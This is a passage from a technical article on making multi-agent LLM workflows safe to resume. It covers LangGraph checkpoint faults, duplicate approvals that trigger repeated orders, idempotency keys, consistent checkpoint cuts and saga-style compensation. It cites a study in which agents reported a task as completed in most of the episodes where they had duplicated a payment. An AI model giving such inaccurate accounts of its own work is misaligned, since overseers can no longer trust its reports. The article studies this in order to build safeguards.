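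If a checkpoint already has an answer, LangGraph deliberately reuses it, so resuming twice with the same answer gives the same result, but resuming with a different answer is blocked. LangGraph's documentation describes returning to a checkpoint both as starting a new branch and as replaying the old one, so a developer can't tell which to expect.

In the test of invalid state, a step added an empty value to a list meant to contain only text, and LangGraph saved it without an error. An error appeared one superstep later, or not at all if this was the last step. From then on, LangGraph's own functions for reading the run's state failed too, so a review tool might have nothing to show the officer. Khan fixed this by checking the state before each save, which produces an error immediately and keeps the last valid checkpoint.

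Both faults appeared in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

### One approval, sixteen orders

LangGraph ignores a repeated answer that arrives after the run has finished, but it can act on both copies if they arrive together. An officer might double-click "approve", or a web server might resend the approval because the first reply was slow. If two processes each receive a copy, both find the question open, continue, and place the order before either has recorded the approval as used.

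Khan had between 2 and 16 processes answer the same paused run, either simultaneously or up to 25 milliseconds apart. Each combination ran ten times on each of two databases, for a total of 400 runs. These should have produced 400 effects, one per run, but produced 2,628. The total would have been 2,640 if every answer had triggered its own effect. With 16 simultaneous answers, the effect occurred 16 times in each of the 20 runs. In the two-process test, the saved state recorded only one branch, so a reviewer wouldn't find the duplicate there.

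The approval stays open for about as long as the approved step takes. When that step lasted two seconds, four answers spread over up to one second all took effect. A step that waits half a minute for a model response would keep the approval open that long. These tests deliberately made the answers overlap, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

The fix is to have each process make an atomic claim before the step runs. Each process tries to insert a row with the run and checkpoint identifiers into a shared database, which accepts only one such row. The database checks for an existing row and writes the new one in a single indivisible operation, so exactly one process succeeds. The others get an error before anything runs. In Khan's tests, the effect then occurred exactly once in every trial, on both databases and with the processes on two machines.

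Khan's first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer. By then the step is already running, so the second process was refused only after its effect had occurred. The claim has to be made earlier, when LangGraph reads the checkpoint and before it decides what to run.

LangGraph uses the same read function to display a paused run, so when the repair is on, opening the run in a review page uses up the approval unless the page marks its request as an inspection. The repair is therefore off by default.

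A process can also crash between claiming the approval and placing the order. The orchestrator should check with the supplier whether the order arrived before letting another process try. Writing the claim and the run's new status in one transaction also helps, because after a restart either both are saved or neither is. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves for a formal model that such a restart preserves exactly the updates committed before the stop.

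### DBOS and later releases

For comparison, Khan ran a similar workflow on DBOS 2.27.0, which records each step's result in a database and replays the results after a crash. DBOS passed every test. After a crash at the approval, it did not repeat the first step. A new branch followed its own answer, and a duplicate answer had no effect.

DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an answer, plus about half a second to start. This delay hardly matters after a review lasting minutes. The duplicate answer arrived after the run had finished, so the test did not cover simultaneous answers. *Safe to Resume?* found that neither paying first nor saving first is safe, so payments to an outside provider still need an idempotency key.

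Users had reported two more faults in LangGraph 1.1 releases that reran completed work after an interrupt. Khan found both fixed in 1.2.9. Since version 1.2.12, developers can specify the form of an officer's answer, for example that an amount must be a number, and LangGraph rejects anything else. This check doesn't cover the agents' state or stop a valid answer from being used twice. According to LangChain's documentation from November 2026, an interrupted step still restarts from its beginning. Developers on a newer version should repeat the tests for changed and simultaneous answers before relying on it.

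### A repeated answer or a new branch?

LangGraph has trouble with second answers partly because information is missing. Khan proves that no system can always handle them correctly unless the request includes a distinguishing mark.

Suppose the officer has approved an order, and the same approval for the same checkpoint arrives again. If the network delivered the message twice, the system must do nothing. If the officer went back to the question and wants a second branch with the same answer, the system must start that branch and place an order in it. The message, the saved state and the time can be identical in both cases. The only difference is whether the officer wants a second order, which the message doesn't specify.

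A system that always reacts the same way is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the system ignores the message with probability *p*, it fails with probability *p* when the officer wanted a branch and with probability 1 − *p* when the message was a duplicate. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more.

A request number distinguishes a resent message, which keeps its original number, from a new request, which gets a new one. A "new branch" flag also works. DBOS has a separate command for starting a branch and accepts an idempotency key with each answer.

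Each branch may place its own order, because the officer asked for the branch. If the company wants only one order in total, every branch has to send the supplier the same idempotency key.

### When the first payment may still be under way

A similar argument applies when the run continues while the outcome of a payment is unknown. An agent could look for the payment and repeat it only if it doesn't find it. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't always prevent a double payment.

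Suppose B's request timed out at 14:02. After the review, at 14:10, B checks the provider's list, finds no payment and pays again. At 14:12, the provider processes the first request. Until then, B could not tell whether the first request was delayed or lost. Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. B must then wait that long, plus the time a payment takes to appear in the list.

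Li measured how nine recent models handle such failures in 25,930 simulated episodes. When told to perform each action exactly once, the strongest models did well only if a check could show whether the action had already happened.

| What happened to the first request | Episodes in which the strongest models duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still under way | 56% |
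| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of episodes even when only the reply was lost. Offering an idempotency key for every write cut the overall duplication rate from 28 to 4 percent, because the agents used the keys without further prompting. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent the first request without a key or used a different key for the second request. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode worked less well than keys.

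The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate. An officer should therefore check the provider's records instead of relying on the agent's report.

### What to do after a rejection

A rejection doesn't have to end the run or undo any work. The right response depends on what has already happened.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The rejected action has not happened, and the other work is sound | Tell B about the rejection and continue |
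| Later work depends on a mistake | Return to a consistent state from before the mistake |
| An effect has happened and is no longer wanted | Compensate for it |
| An effect has happened and is still useful | Keep it, and make sure the agents don't repeat it |

A single rejection can call for several of these. Suppose the officer rejects B's order because C researched the wrong product. The agents have to go back and someone has to recover the deposit, but the market report that C bought may still be worth keeping.

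### Recovery lines and the domino effect

To go back, the orchestrator needs one checkpoint from each agent, and together these must form a consistent cut. Elnozahy and colleagues call the most recent such set the recovery line. In a framework that saves all agents at the end of each superstep, every full checkpoint is a consistent cut. If agents save independently, the recovery line may be much earlier than the point the officer intended to return to.

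Suppose A and B each have a checkpoint from the start of the run, and then:

1. B asks A for 3,000 euros, and A receives the request.
2. A saves checkpoint A1.
3. A sends the money, and B receives it.
4. B saves checkpoint B1.
5. B sends A a draft order, and A receives it.
6. A saves checkpoint A2.

The officer rejects the draft and wants B to return to B1, just before B sent it. A can't stay at A2, where it has already received the draft, so A returns to A1. But at B1, B has received money that A has not yet sent at A1, so B returns to the start. At A1, A has received a request that B has not yet made at the start, so A returns to the start as well. This is the domino effect mentioned earlier, and it leaves the officer unable to use any of the three checkpoints the agents saved.

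Elnozahy and colleagues describe three ways to prevent it. The agents can coordinate their checkpoints, for example with markers. They can attach information to their messages that the receiver uses to decide when to save an extra checkpoint. Or they can log their messages and other unpredictable events, return to an old checkpoint and replay the log up to the desired point. In the example, A and B could start from the beginning and replay steps 1 to 4 with the recorded model responses.

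### Which checkpoints can belong together?

The vector clock test described earlier checks a complete set of checkpoints. An officer may have only one or two in mind, such as the state before A sent the money, and need to know whether the other agents have checkpoints that would complete a consistent snapshot. Netzer and Xu (1993), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Consistent Global Snapshots*, proved exactly when such checkpoints exist.

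It isn't enough that the chosen checkpoints don't depend on each other. Suppose B has a checkpoint B0 from the start of a run, and then:

1. A saves checkpoint A1.
2. B asks C for a price. C receives the request and saves checkpoint C1.
3. A sends B 3,000 euros.
4. B receives the money and saves checkpoint B1.

Nothing in A1 influenced C1 or the other way round, but neither of B's checkpoints fits both.

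| B's checkpoint | Together with A1 | Together with C1 |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Fits | C has received a request that B has not sent |
| B1 | B has received money that A has not sent | Fits |

The two messages form what Netzer and Xu call a zigzag path from A1 to C1. *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (2017) defines such a path as one that starts with a message sent after the first checkpoint and ends with a message received before the second. Each agent along the way receives one message and sends the next. Unlike in a chain of causes, it may send the next message before it receives the previous one, as long as it saves no checkpoint in between. B did this when it asked C for the price before A's money arrived.

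A set of checkpoints can be part of a consistent state if and only if no zigzag path leads from any of them to another or back to itself. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Partial Orders for Modeling Concurrent Computations* (2014) calls a checkpoint that fits into no consistent state "useless". In the domino example, A1 is useless because A received B's request before A1 and sent the money after it, and B saved no checkpoint between sending the request and receiving the money. If B had saved one then, that checkpoint and A1 would have formed a consistent pair. B1 is useless for a similar reason.

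### Compensating for what has already happened

Restoring the agents' state doesn't bring back the deposit. Planarian can undo logged database changes, but for most outside services the agents need a new action that makes up for the old one, such as a refund or a cancellation.

The saga pattern, which dates from 1987, pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies it to teams of agents. In the paper's example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel booking fails, the system can cancel the train, the first hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, because each later booking depends on earlier ones. The system tracks these dependencies so that it cancels only the affected bookings. A language model writes the compensating steps, and the system validates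 them before the run begins.

Compensation rarely restores the original situation. A cancellation may cost a fee, and a correction can't make a customer forget the first email. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Compensating actions are themselves effects, so they should pass through the same gate as payments. An officer who rejects an order for headsets has not necessarily agreed to pay a fee to cancel the delivery.

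There is little evidence yet on how well agents compensate. Chang and Geng ran their tests in March 2025, on four scheduling problems and with models that are now old. In one test, after news of a traffic jam at 1:00 p.m., DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1:05, although under the existing plan the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent replanning after a rejection could similarly overlook a payment it has already made. SagaLLM therefore keeps a permanent log of completed actions for the agents to plan from.

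### A record that survives going back

Once an agent goes back to a point before a payment, its conversation no longer includes that payment, so it may decide to pay again. An idempotency key may not prevent this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the model writes the request again and may give it a new reference number, so the bank sees a new payment. The reference number can change even at the model's least random setting, because small rounding differences can change the model's output.

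Their proposed system logs every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a return to an earlier state, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

- If only details such as the reference number differ, the system returns the recorded reply and doesn't repeat the call.
- If the substance differs, for example the recipient, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
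- If the call depends on a single-use permission that is already spent, the system informs the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues have not tested this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model can make mistakes. For instance, it might treat a legitimate second order for 100 headsets as a repeat of the first. For approved actions, a simpler method seems safer. The orchestrator can create the idempotency key when the officer approves the order and store it outside the checkpoints, so that the key stays the same whatever the model writes.

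The record of used approvals also belongs outside the checkpoints. Suppose B places an approved order, and the officer then takes the run back to the moment just after the approval. In the restored state, the approval appears unused, so an orchestrator relying on that state could let B place a second order with it. The orchestrator should instead check the claims in the shared database, which show that the approval has been used, and ask the officer again.

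Zhang and Liu keep their record of attempted actions outside the restored state so that going back doesn't erase it. They also require separate permission for the next action, because an action can be unsafe even if it starts from a sound checkpoint. B's conversation from 14:02 may be usable, but if the payment B requested at that time could still go through, the orchestrator should not let B send it again without the original key.
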